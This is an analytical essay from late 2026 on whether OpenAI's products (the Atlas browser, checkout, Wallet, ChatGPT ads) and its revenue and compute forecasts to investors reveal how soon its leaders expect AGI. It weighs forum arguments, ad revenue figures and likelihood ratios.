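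OpenAI closed its Atlas browser on August 9, 2026, after announcing the closure in July. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT desktop app got a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and that agents got a separate browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also moved some of Atlas's features into an extension for Google Chrome, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). James Sun of OpenAI said the new features built on lessons from people who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". The new features do closely resemble the old ones, which supports his claim, although companies also tend to say such things about products they are closing.

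### Competing explanations

After Atlas came out, people on an online forum discussed why OpenAI was making products like Atlas and Sora. Nobody offered inside knowledge, but together they gave most of the possible answers.

Some people reply that the browser is part of the work toward AGI. A superintelligence would probably deal with much of the world through a browser, so building a browser that works well with AI should help OpenAI develop an AI that can do real tasks. OpenAI could also train its models on records of an AI acting as an agent in the browser. This fits what the labs say they are building, since Anthropic's description of powerful AI includes using a computer as a person would, and much economically valuable work takes place in a browser.

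Another participant wanted to believe that AI progress was stalling, but thought it more likely that OpenAI wanted to become an "everything app", a single service for most of what people do online. On this view, the company's valuation makes sense only if it takes over several existing industries. Altman had described much the same plan to Thompson in March 2025. He wanted three or four products as big as ChatGPT, sold as one subscription, and he expected new kinds of browsers and devices. Thompson asked whether a site with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be worth more in five years. "The 1-billion user site I think," Altman said. He compared AGI to the transistor, which became cheap and ended up in everything, and thought having it would not set a company apart.

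If Altman meant this, the critics have the relationship between products and AGI backwards, because a company that expects AGI to become a commodity has to own something else by the time it arrives. But someone who expected AGI to upend the economy by 2028 probably wouldn't care so much about a website's value in 2030. The answer suggests that Altman either expected AGI after 2028 or expected it to change less than the term implies. His remark about AGI "whooshing by" suggests he expected less change.

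A third group of replies was more skeptical. One participant doubted that AGI was still OpenAI's only goal, and thought the products would let it survive as an ordinary technology company if AGI took decades. Another thought progress had stalled, and argued that OpenAI could have pursued engagement from 2023 but had better options then. In this participant's view, those options had failed by 2025 because training larger models brought diminishing returns and models that reason at length were too inefficient to scale.

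Later events have weakened the stalled-progress explanation. OpenAI reached its goal of an AI research intern in September 2026, less than a year after Atlas came out. Its leaders could still have believed in 2025 that progress was stalling, but Altman described the everything-app strategy in March of that year, when he was publicly confident about AGI. The hedging explanation is harder to rule out.

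The person who started the discussion also suggested that OpenAI might be short of AI researchers rather than money. If so, it could hire other engineers to build products without slowing its research, and the products would justify building data centers that the researchers could use later. This explains checkout better than it explains Sora, because Sora used chips that OpenAI needed for other things.

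### Whether the products supply training data

The training-data argument is the easiest of these to test, because OpenAI says publicly what it collects. Its help page *ChatGPT Atlas* describes two settings. The first, which was off by default, let OpenAI train on the pages a user browsed, except those on sites that did not allow its web crawler. The second is ChatGPT's general setting for training on chats. If a user had enabled it, OpenAI could also train on their chats in Atlas, including any pages they had attached to a question and any browser memories that informed the answer. OpenAI did not train on any content from business and enterprise accounts.

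The argument depends most on records of ordinary people working through a task from start to finish. OpenAI did not train on these by default, but it might still have got a useful number from users who opted in. If Atlas had a million users and 1% opted in, OpenAI would have had the browsing records of 10,000 people. However, raw browsing records are poor training data because they rarely show what the person was trying to do or whether they succeeded.

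Agent mode should have produced better data, since the user states the task at the start. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) mentions buttons for stopping the agent and for taking over from it. A user who takes over marks the point where the agent went wrong, or at least where the user lost patience with it. OpenAI's help page doesn't make clear whether the company counts a record of the agent's clicks as part of a chat. If it does, agent mode is the best support for the training-data argument.

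Even so, OpenAI did not need Atlas to start building such agents. By March 2025, seven months before Atlas launched, it was offering developers the model behind Operator, its earlier agent for using a computer. It could also have collected instructions, clicks and results without maintaining a browser, by paying people to do tasks while it recorded their screens. Atlas added access to people's own accounts and habits, which are messier than anything a lab would set up.

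Checkout in ChatGPT is a much weaker example of a product that could teach an agent to use websites. ChatGPT sent the order straight to the merchant's computers, so the agent did not have to find the right button, fill in a form or notice an unexpected delivery charge. A simulated shop would teach more of these skills. A lab can build one with confusing menus and misleading prices, let an agent shop there millions of times without spending real money, and check automatically whether it bought the right item for the right amount.

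Real purchases show which recommendations people trusted enough to pay for, which no simulation can. That is useful for recommending products, but it is hard to see how it would help with AGI, and Instant Checkout produced few purchases anyway. OpenAI doesn't seem to have needed purchase data even for shopping. The November assistant ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, trained specifically for shopping tasks, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT can now handle complex shopping research*. It came out eight weeks after the checkout, when OpenAI could have had very little purchase data to train on.

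Wallet is more plausibly useful practice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that websites might block agents by accident and that fraud systems have to learn to recognize agents' purchases. OpenAI is starting with a small group of users in order to learn. A simulated shop cannot show whether a bank will decline a payment because an AI made it. But these are obstacles to using a capable agent rather than to building one, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected obstacles of this kind to take years to clear.

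### Payback, diversion and motive

Instant Checkout would have earned back its cost quickly if people had used it. The merchants already had the goods, Stripe supplied much of the payment system, and OpenAI would have collected its fee with each sale. The project also diverted few researchers and almost no compute. A company would want a 4 percent commission whether it expected AGI in three years or thirty. The likelihood ratio for the checkout is therefore very close to one, and its withdrawal is equally weak evidence about timelines.

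Atlas is better evidence for the critics. The browser was free, and OpenAI could earn money from it only by getting people to subscribe for agent mode or perhaps by showing them ads later. Persuading people to switch browsers is slow. It is hard to estimate how much effort Atlas diverted from AGI research because OpenAI has not said how many people worked on it. Bookmark importing and parental controls have nothing to do with AGI, but the engineers who made agent mode faster and more reliable would probably have been working on agents anyway.

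OpenAI described Atlas as a step toward a future in which agents do most of the browsing. If it expected that future within three years, it had less reason to spend effort on a browser for people to use themselves. It might still have wanted one because people will take time to trust an agent with their accounts, and watching it work in a browser could help build that trust. But an extension for another company's browser would have served much of the same purpose, as OpenAI seems to have decided in the end. A company with a short timeline was perhaps 80 percent as likely to launch Atlas as one with a long timeline, a likelihood ratio of 0.8.

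Nine months is a short trial for a browser. OpenAI dropped the part that required people to change their habits and kept the parts that agents use, as a company in a hurry to build agents would. Stan attributed the closure to competition with Anthropic, which would explain the hurry as well as an expectation that AGI is near.

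## Advertising in ChatGPT

The best-known version of the argument is Hassabis's question about why a company close to AGI would bother with ads. Ads also have the simplest defense of any OpenAI product, which is that they bring in money and OpenAI needs a great deal of it. The strength of that defense depends on how much ads bring in and how much OpenAI needs.

### From "last resort" to launch

Altman made his most quoted remark about ads in a talk at Harvard's Memorial Church on May 1, 2024, according to the description of Harvard Business School's recording, *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*. He said that he hated ads, that they set a company's interests against its users', and that mixing them with AI was "uniquely unsettling". Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quotes him at length. He preferred to have richer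 people pay for ChatGPT so that everyone else could use it for free, and he called ads a last resort.

Altman had softened on ads well before the launch, so his earlier phrase "last resort" is weak evidence that OpenAI launched them because its other plans had fallen short. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* follows the change through his interviews. By mid-2025 he was "not totally against" ads, and in a later conversation with Stratechery he praised Instagram's for showing him things he would never have found otherwise. OpenAI was by then hiring people to build an ad platform, and an internal document included a forecast of $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization". Simo, who joined in August 2025, had built up Facebook's mobile advertising during a decade at Meta, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is running a mature advertising operation just 6 months after launch*.

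Altman was still talking confidently about AGI while he warmed to ads, so a loss of faith does not obviously explain the change.

The marketing news site PPC Land describes ChatGPT's ads as arriving after a delay of months. On December 2, 2025, OpenAI had issued a "code red" directive that put the company's resources into improving ChatGPT. Simo announced a US test of ads on January 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The first of her post's five principles tied advertising to OpenAI's mission. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar made the same connection at Davos the following week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes her as saying that AGI was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

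That is an argument about who should have access to AI, and OpenAI could make it whether it expected AGI in 2028 or 2048.

### How OpenAI chooses and sells the ads

The test began on February 9 with logged-in adults in the US who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads. Free users can turn ads off but then get fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

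Labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI matches each ad to the topic of the conversation, so someone who asks for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. Unless the user has turned personalization off, OpenAI can also use their past chats and earlier reactions to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among the advertisers and places the winning ad.

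OpenAI at first charged advertisers a reported $60 per thousand views, three times Meta's average (Tubefilter), and required them to spend at least $50,000. In May it opened a self-service tool, dropped the minimum and let advertisers pay only when somebody clicked (Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*). By the end of August, most campaigns paid per click or bid for a particular result, such as a sale. These terms are better for advertisers, because they pay nothing for an ad that everyone ignores.

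OpenAI made several promises about keeping ads apart from the rest of ChatGPT:

- Ads do not influence the answers.
- Advertisers never see or buy anyone's conversations.
- OpenAI does not try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT.
- During the test, no ads go to users who are under 18 or whom OpenAI predicts to be, and none appear near health, mental health or politics.

Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT's ads are labeled much more easily than whether commercial motives influence its answers. In shopping, OpenAI has not always kept commercial motives and answers far apart, as the ranking of merchants by Instant Checkout showed. Advertisers also get more detailed reports than they did at launch, when they received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI has since added tools that connect an ad to what the customer did afterwards on the advertiser's website. These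 tools don't break the promise about conversations, but they make ChatGPT's ads more like other companies' ads.

If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, the ads do nothing to improve the main model. They can help OpenAI reach AGI only by bringing in revenue. Building a browser, by contrast, might help OpenAI train an agent to use websites.

### How fast the revenue grew

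OpenAI reports its ad revenue as an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Less than two months after launch, the rate had passed $100 million and ChatGPT had more than 600 advertisers, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the rate had reached $1 billion by August 31. In October the ads were running in 83 countries, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

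Friar gave the latest figures at an industry event in early December. She said ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30 (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)).

The $3 billion annualized rate may not last. Around Cyber Monday, shops advertise heavily and bid against each other for the same ad space, which raises both the number of ads sold and their price. Both usually fall after the shopping period, but annualizing revenue from those days assumes they stay high all year. It is unclear which days Friar used, but if the spike lasted a week, the extra $1 billion a year amounts to only about $19 million in revenue actually collected. The $2 billion rate is a better guide to the underlying business, although it may also include some early holiday spending.

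A run rate also overstates what a growing company has taken in. Friar put OpenAI's total run rate for 2025 at more than $20 billion in a blog post that The American Bazaar summarized. The Daily Upside cites a CNBC report that the company generated $13.1 billion in revenue that year.

OpenAI has not published its total ad revenue for 2026. A rough estimate is $0.9 billion, if the run rate grew steadily between the reported figures and stays at $3 billion through December. That is close to the $1 billion in the internal document from 2025. It is far below the $2.5 billion for 2026 that OpenAI had given investors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

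Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* suggested in the summer that holiday spending might help OpenAI reach the target, but even the Cyber Monday pace amounts to only $250 million a month. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott thought the target nearly impossible. He called the August announcement "both incredibly impressive and terribly disappointing", and the figures since then support both descriptions.

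### Advertisers' doubts

Some advertisers are still only testing ChatGPT. Peter Jaffray, who runs a Canadian marketing agency, bought a small campaign in Ontario and Alberta and got no interested buyers. About 0.6 percent of the people who saw the ads clicked on them, compared with the 2 percent he generally gets from search ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* contrasts his experience with that of Evan Engler, an ad buyer who got a higher click rate from ChatGPT than from Meta or Google after turning on a new bidding option. Engler conceded that the three were hard to compare because he spent very different amounts on them. Jaffray asked Engler whether the clicks had led to sales, but Engler did not reply publicly.

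Two ad buyers are too few to prove much either way, but Jaffray's question is a good one. A person might see an ad in ChatGPT, ask a follow-up question, and buy the product three days later after searching for it by name. The advertiser cannot easily tell whether the ad helped. In AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, Rajeev Nair of the measurement company Lifesight said the company needed about six months of data to work this out, and that advertisers' money would stay in "test" budgets until then. Other buyers complained that they could not compare their results with competitors' and that OpenAI gave them little guidance on targeting ads.

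OpenAI had also given many advertisers free credits to get them started, but it told AdExchanger that it did not count these in the $1 billion.

The number of advertisers has grown faster than the revenue. In late August, 20,000 advertisers were spending at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about $50,000 each. If there were still about 100,000 advertisers when the run rate reached $2 billion, the average had dropped to $20,000. Small businesses joined once OpenAI removed the minimum, which would lower the average even if existing advertisers spent as much as before. OpenAI has also been cutting prices, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. Advertisers can cut test budgets quickly, and the next few months should show whether they stay after the novelty wears off and the holidays end.

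### The compute-funding reply

The usual answer to Hassabis is that ads pay for the computing power that AGI requires. *Of course they're putting ads in AI* (Kim, 2026) supports part of this answer by explaining why few users subscribe. Kim, who invests in consumer companies for Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that 5 to 10 percent of ChatGPT's users pay for it. Programmers will happily pay $20 or even $200 a month because the tool does a large part of their job. Most other people use ChatGPT to write emails, look things up or get advice, and for them a subscription is hard to justify.

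Every answer uses computing power, so a free service costs more to run as more people use it, and subscriptions from a small minority of users have to cover that cost. Ads bring in income from the free users, which OpenAI can spend on compute. When the ad test began, OpenAI wrote that ads help pay for the infrastructure behind the free and Go plans and let it keep improving what those plans can do.

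Ads suit ChatGPT much better than they suited Sora, because a text answer costs far less to generate than a video. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, OpenAI earned 6 cents per ad view. It would have needed about 22 views to cover the estimated $1.30 cost of a ten-second video.

Still, the advertising income per person is small. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if at most a tenth of them pay, at least 900 million do not. Advertising income of $3 billion a year would be about $3.30 for each of those 900 million people. A subscriber on the $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year, about 70 times as much.

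OpenAI does not publish what it costs to serve a free user, so it is hard to know whether $3.30 covers it. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the company's total computing bill for 2025 at more than $9 billion. If a third of that went on free users, ads at the current pace would have covered all of it. The third is a guess, and OpenAI now has more users and a larger bill, but the revenue and the cost are at least comparable.

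Ad revenue is small compared with OpenAI's total losses. In November 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. An ad run rate of $3 billion is $0.75 billion a quarter, or about 7 percent of that loss. It is also about 6 percent of OpenAI's total annualized revenue, which The Wall Street Journal put at around $50 billion at the end of November.

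Both percentages overstate the contribution of ads, because they use the Cyber Monday pace. Ads reached a $1 billion run rate only two-thirds of the way through the third quarter, so they probably earned about $250 million in that quarter, or 2.5 percent of revenue. The reported loss already includes this revenue.

The comparison also uses ad revenue rather than profit. OpenAI has to pay the people who sell the ads and the engineers who build the system, and run the model that picks each ad. If these costs took half the revenue, ads at the current pace would reduce the loss by 3 to 4 percent. Ads could also raise or lower subscription revenue, since some users will upgrade to avoid them and others will stay on a free plan that has become more generous.

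At the $2 an hour assumed in the estimates of Sora's costs, $3 billion a year would rent about 170,000 GPUs around the clock, eight times as many as the money Sora was losing could have rented. But OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute through 2030, according to a CNBC report cited by The Daily Upside. Spread evenly over five years, that is $120 billion a year, and $3 billion would cover 2.5 percent of it.

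Ads do help pay for OpenAI's compute, but in 2026 they covered very little of it. OpenAI could have done almost all of the same research without the ad revenue. The reply that OpenAI runs ads to fund compute becomes persuasive only if ad revenue grows many times over, as OpenAI has told investors it will.

Another difficulty is that labs can't immediately turn money into computing power. When all the leading labs are short of it, as they were in March 2026, extra money mostly pays for data centers that will open later. OpenAI has also promised to use ads to give free users looser usage limits, which increases demand for the chips it already has. In the short run, selling ads could leave slightly less computing power for research.

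A stronger objection than the one about ads concerns the free service, which takes far more compute than the ads do. If chips are scarce and AGI is near, a critic could ask why OpenAI doesn't cut the free service back sharply, which would save money and remove the need for ads to fund it. OpenAI has reasons to keep it. Many paying customers presumably started on the free version, Friar's point about access is part of the company's stated mission, and Altman told Thompson that he valued a site with a billion users above the best model. But ChatGPT has been free since 2022, so the free service is hardly evidence that OpenAI's expectations changed when the ads arrived.

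### What the ads divert

OpenAI has not published a headcount for its advertising business. According to a chart of the sales organization quoted by PPC Land, no public source identifies whom the team reports to now that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, has moved to special projects.

Most of the known senior hires came from commercial jobs outside OpenAI. David Dugan, who runs ad sales, spent 12 years at Meta managing relationships with advertisers and their agencies (MediaPost's *Meta Ad Veteran David Dugan To Head OpenAI Ads Team*). Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, used to run Slack, and neither she nor Dugan would otherwise be training models.

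The engineers are a harder case, because the people who adapted a language model to read conversations and run auctions could also have done useful work on OpenAI's main models. There may have been a handful of them or a few dozen. But Meta and Google have spent twenty years training specialists in ad systems, so OpenAI can hire for most of this work without drawing on its research staff. The Information reports that OpenAI has been recruiting from Meta.

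The model that chooses ads also needs chips, because it has to process a very large number of conversations. But choosing an ad should take much less computation than writing a full answer, and a company can use a small model for it. The looser limits for free users probably require more chips than the ad system.

Of OpenAI's scarce resources, management attention is the one with the most evidence, and ads seem to have been a fairly low priority for it. OpenAI delayed them during the code red while it worked on ChatGPT. According to The Information, ads seemed at times like an afterthought in 2026 while OpenAI competed with Anthropic for software developers, and became a priority only in the months before October. OpenAI doesn't appear to have given up on better models to sell ads, though it was competing for customers in both cases.

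### Payback on either timeline

Investment in advertising pays back unusually fast. OpenAI already had the users, the app and the data centers, so its main new expenses were staff and software. Ads were earning it about $8 million a month by late March, less than two months after the launch, and about $83 million a month by the end of August. Unless the team is very large, the ad business has probably covered its running costs by now, though OpenAI has not released the figures needed to check this.

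The launch of ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 is weak evidence about when OpenAI's leaders expect AGI. Ads would provide almost three years of income even if AGI arrived at the start of 2029, and leaders who expected it in 2040 would want the same income for longer.

The ads fit a short AGI timeline better in one respect. Altman worried at Harvard that ads would turn the company's interests against its users'. That damage builds up slowly, while the revenue arrives immediately, so a company that cared mostly about the next three years would mind it less than one that expected to compete with Google for decades.

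The long wait before the launch is also strange if OpenAI privately did not expect AGI soon. Kim repeats Thompson's argument that OpenAI should have started showing ads much earlier, when ChatGPT was well ahead of Google's Gemini and users would have got used to them. A company that thought AGI was far off would have gained the most from following that advice. OpenAI ignored it for years, although Altman's dislike of ads may be enough to explain the delay.

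On the other hand, OpenAI is building an ad business that will keep its value only if the economy stays recognizable. It sells ads in 83 countries and has agreements with the big agencies and more than 50 technology partners. All of this will be worth most in the 2030s, if people still shop around for products then. A company that expected its own systems to do most economically valuable work by 2029 might have built a simpler ad business, or raised a little more from investors instead of selling ads.

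That last consideration deserves only a little weight, because investors also like to see a working ad business. A company that expected AGI soon was perhaps 90 percent as likely to start selling ads in 2026 as one that expected it later. This likelihood ratio of 0.9 makes the ads weaker evidence than the Atlas browser, which earned less and required more of its users.

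## The revenue forecasts shown to investors

Ads covered very little of OpenAI's computing bill in 2026, so the claim that they fund its work on AGI depends on how much they earn later and how soon. OpenAI has given investors its own forecasts of ad revenue but has not published them. Reporters pieced them together from internal documents and unnamed sources, so most of the assumptions behind them are unknown.

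### The forecasts in order

In April 2025, nine months before OpenAI announced ads, The Information obtained the company's revenue forecasts through 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* lists $13 billion for 2025, $29 billion for 2026, $125 billion for 2029 and $174 billion for 2030. MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads* reports that OpenAI expected revenue from free users to grow from $1 billion in 2026 to about $25 billion in 2029, a fifth of that year's total. OpenAI had not decided whether this money would come from ads or from commissions on purchases. In December 2024, Friar had said that OpenAI had "no active plans to pursue advertising".

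Battelle (2025: *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*) called the figures fantasy because revenue would have to double every year for five years. He also noted that the report relied on current and potential investors.

That summer OpenAI showed investors a larger revenue forecast of about $200 billion for 2030. It also expected an operating loss of roughly $74 billion in 2028, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025).

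The November 2025 forecast, in which shopping and ads supplied about a fifth of revenue, also projected that at least 220 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, would pay for subscriptions by 2030. Around the same time, a podcast host asked Altman whether OpenAI could reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028 or 2029, and he replied, "How about '27?", according to PYMNTS.

In February 2026 OpenAI raised its 2030 revenue forecast again, to more than $280 billion, and told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by then. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) adds that the company was about to close the first part of a funding round likely to bring in over $100 billion. In April, Axios published OpenAI's forecast that revenue from ads alone would rise from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030.

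In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI forecast $350 billion of revenue in 2030, twice its April 2025 forecast. It also expected to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the $600 billion and $856 billion figures may not cover the same things.

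OpenAI had presented the $600 billion as a reduction from the $1.4 trillion of commitments that Altman talked about in 2025. But those commitments covered about eight years, which is $875 billion over five years if spread evenly, so by July OpenAI was roughly back at its original pace.

### When the ad money would arrive

The April 2026 forecast is the most useful one for judging timelines, because it gives a separate figure for ads in each year.

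| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Running total | Share of the five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 1% |
| 2027 | $11 billion | $13.5 billion | 7% |
| 2028 | $25 billion | $38.5 billion | 20% |
| 2029 | $53 billion | $91.5 billion | 48% |
| 2030 | $100 billion | $191.5 billion | 100% |

The total of $191.5 billion is about a third of the $600 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute, or 22 percent of the later figure of $856 billion. An ad business of this size would pay for a large part of OpenAI's data centers, so the compute-funding defense looks much better on these figures than on the 2026 results.

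Most of the forecast ad revenue would arrive after 2028, though. About a fifth of the total, $38.5 billion, arrives by the end of that year, and more than half arrives in 2030. Suppose OpenAI's leaders thought in April 2026 that AGI was less than three years away. If they spent the $600 billion on compute evenly over five years, they would spend $360 billion by the end of 2028, and ads would cover 11 percent of that, before the cost of running the ad business. Compute spending probably rises over the period, which would make the share somewhat larger. On the other hand, ads seem to have earned less than half of the $2.5 billion forecast for 2026.

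The forecast therefore looks like a plan for a long commercial effort. OpenAI assumed that its products would have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, more than twice as many as ChatGPT has now. If 8.5 percent of them paid, as OpenAI forecast in November, ads would have to bring in about $40 a year from each of the others to meet the forecast. At the Cyber Monday pace, ads bring in about $3.30. To close that gap, OpenAI has to persuade advertisers in dozens of countries to move money from Google and Meta, prove to them that the ads work, and show users more or better ads without driving them away.

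Growing the ads to $100 billion a year differs from launching them because most of the reward comes at the end. It also depends on a fairly ordinary economy in 2030, which is more likely if AGI has not arrived by then.

Outside analysts disagree about whether OpenAI can meet these forecasts. New Street Research projected in July 2026 that ChatGPT would pass $100 billion in ad revenue in less than four years. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) described that figure as remarkably bullish. Emarketer doubted that OpenAI would meet even its 2026 target.

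### How a 2030 forecast can buy compute in 2026

The timing matters less if OpenAI can spend money before earning it. Selling shares lets it do roughly that, because investors pay now for revenue they expect later. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which means it sold about 14 percent of the company.

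A rough calculation shows how much an ad forecast might be worth in a round like that one. Suppose an investor thinks an ad business with $100 billion of annual revenue would be worth $500 billion in 2030, but gives OpenAI only a one-in-four chance of building it. The expected value in 2030 is then $125 billion. If the investor wants a return of 25 percent a year, that is worth about $51 billion in 2026, and 14 percent of it is about $7 billion.

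All of these inputs except the size of the stake are invented, and an investor with less confidence in ads would pay far less. But $7 billion is about eight times what ChatGPT's ads probably earned in 2026, so the money investors put in because of the forecast may well have bought more computing power that year than the ad revenue did.

OpenAI's forecast of $153 billion in ad revenue in 2029 and 2030 could be useful even to a company that expects AGI in 2028, because the company can raise money now by selling investors a share of that revenue. If AGI then arrives and makes the ad business irrelevant, the investors will own part of the company that built it, so they will probably not object to losing the ad revenue.

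OpenAI needed investors. Smith wrote in 2025 that Altman's strategy required near-constant fundraising. According to the July 2026 forecast, OpenAI would use up the $122 billion by 2028. *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, describes the company as trying to persuade investors to fund its spending now in exchange for promised long-term returns. Axios likewise saw the ad forecast as part of OpenAI's effort to convince investors, including future buyers of its stock, that it had several sources of revenue that would grow along with its compute costs.

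Ads are especially good for this purpose because investors already understand them. Google and Meta have published the revenue and profits of their ad businesses for many years. Nobody has ever sold an AGI, so investors have little basis for valuing a one-in-five chance of building one. But even an investor who dismisses everything Altman says about superintelligence can work out what $40 a year from each of 2.5 billion people would be worth. The ad forecast is there for investors who doubt him, since those who believe him hardly need it. Its prominence may therefore reflect what OpenAI thinks of its investors more than what it thinks of AGI.

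A company that needed this much money would show investors a forecast like this whether it expected AGI in 2028 or in 2045. This is the main strength of the fundraising reply, but it also means the forecast is not evidence of a short timeline.

The reply also explains why OpenAI shows the forecast, but not whether its leaders believe it. Giving investors figures it knew to be impossible could be fraud, so the leaders presumably think $100 billion of ad revenue in 2030 is achievable. They must therefore give some real probability to people still looking at ads in 2030. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2029 at 60 percent could do that honestly, since they would still see a 40 percent chance that AGI had not arrived by then, in which case the ad business could grow as forecast.

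### Are the forecasts too small?

In a 2025 online forum discussion of the case for AGI by 2030, one participant pointed out that OpenAI expected about $100 to $120 billion of revenue in 2029 and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027, while Microsoft was already making about $250 billion a year. The forecasts are very large for young companies, but someone who reads that AGI is coming in 2027 would expect far more than a company with a seventh of Microsoft's revenue. The participant conceded that businesses take time to adopt AI and that the labs cannot capture all the value they create.

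The person defending short timelines replied that revenue should lag well behind what the models can do. In this account, AI revenue keeps growing two- to fourfold a year, mostly from a few fields where AI is easy to adopt, such as programming. Then AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research. The labs devote most of their computing power to that research and may reach AGI without selling much more to outsiders. Revenue explodes only afterwards, and no company would include that growth in a presentation to investors.

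The defender admitted that the forecast of $100 billion in 2029 was harder to reconcile with this story, and suggested that OpenAI kept the figure down partly because investors would not believe a higher one.

A skeptic then asked whether OpenAI was supposed to be telling the truth when it said AGI was coming soon and lying when it said the opposite. The defender replied that neither claim deserved much trust. In the defender's view, people should examine the evidence about AI progress for themselves and listen to the companies mainly about which specific abilities to expect in the next two or three years.

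The skeptics are right that OpenAI did not build its 2025 forecast around AGI. One sign is that forecast revenue more than doubles in 2026 but then grows more slowly every year, down to 39 percent in 2030. Growth slows in the same way at a successful software company as it gets bigger. If OpenAI had expected its systems to start outperforming people at most economically valuable work in 2028, and had put this in the forecast, growth should have picked up around then.

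The forecast for AI agents is even harder to reconcile with AGI by 2029. OpenAI expected about $29 billion in revenue from agents that year and reportedly planned to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month for each one. Even at the lowest price, that would pay for only about 1.2 million agents, compared with more than 160 million human workers in the United States alone. OpenAI was not planning on low prices at the time, but competition might force them down so far that $29 billion would buy a vast amount of work. That would fit Altman's view that AGI will become cheap and ordinary.

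OpenAI's leaders were willing to ask investors for money using forecasts with no visible sign of AGI. They may have privately expected something different, since a company can leave its most extreme scenario out of a financial forecast.

The defender has a good case for the next year or two. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in late 2026, within the predicted range of two to four times a year. Programming became the main market in which OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and AI began to do a substantial part of the labs' own research, even though ordinary businesses had not handed most of their work to AI. OpenAI's April 2025 forecast of $54 billion for 2027 was therefore compatible with AGI being close.

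The claim that investors would not have believed higher figures is weaker, because it can excuse almost any forecast. Investors also kept buying shares as OpenAI doubled its forecast for 2030 between April 2025 and July 2026, so they were evidently willing to accept much more than $174 billion. But they may have wanted to see results first, which would give the claim some support. OpenAI forecast $13 billion of revenue for 2025 and earned almost exactly that, and by July 2026 it expected $36 billion for the year, up from an earlier forecast of $29 billion. Battelle's word "fantasy" has not held up well so far, although the years with the hardest targets are still to come.

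Even the new forecast shows no sign of AGI. Revenue was due to grow by about 175 percent from 2025 to 2026, then by an average of about 77 percent a year, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI had more credibility with investors in 2026 than a year earlier, and its leaders were talking about AGI within a couple of years, but they still forecast slower growth.

The question about sincerity is fair, and "trust neither" is mostly the right answer. Another participant in the discussion argued that AI executives have to promise AGI soon to satisfy their investors. This could be true even if those investors would laugh at an AGI-sized forecast, because an investor can pay something extra for a small chance of AGI while insisting that the main forecast rest on products that exist.

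Still, the skeptics are right that the revenue forecasts are somewhat better evidence of what OpenAI expects than its blog posts. Investors can check a forecast for 2026 when the year is over, and a company that misses badly will have trouble raising money again. Altman's statements about AGI have no dates, so they can never quite be proved wrong.

### Spending, and the latest figures

The forecasts also cover spending, which fits a short timeline better than the revenue does, but critics who cite the revenue usually ignore it. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to spend $46 billion more cash than it took in through 2028. By July 2026 it expected that gap to be $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. OpenAI did not have to plan for losses this large, since Smith reports that Friar said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to.

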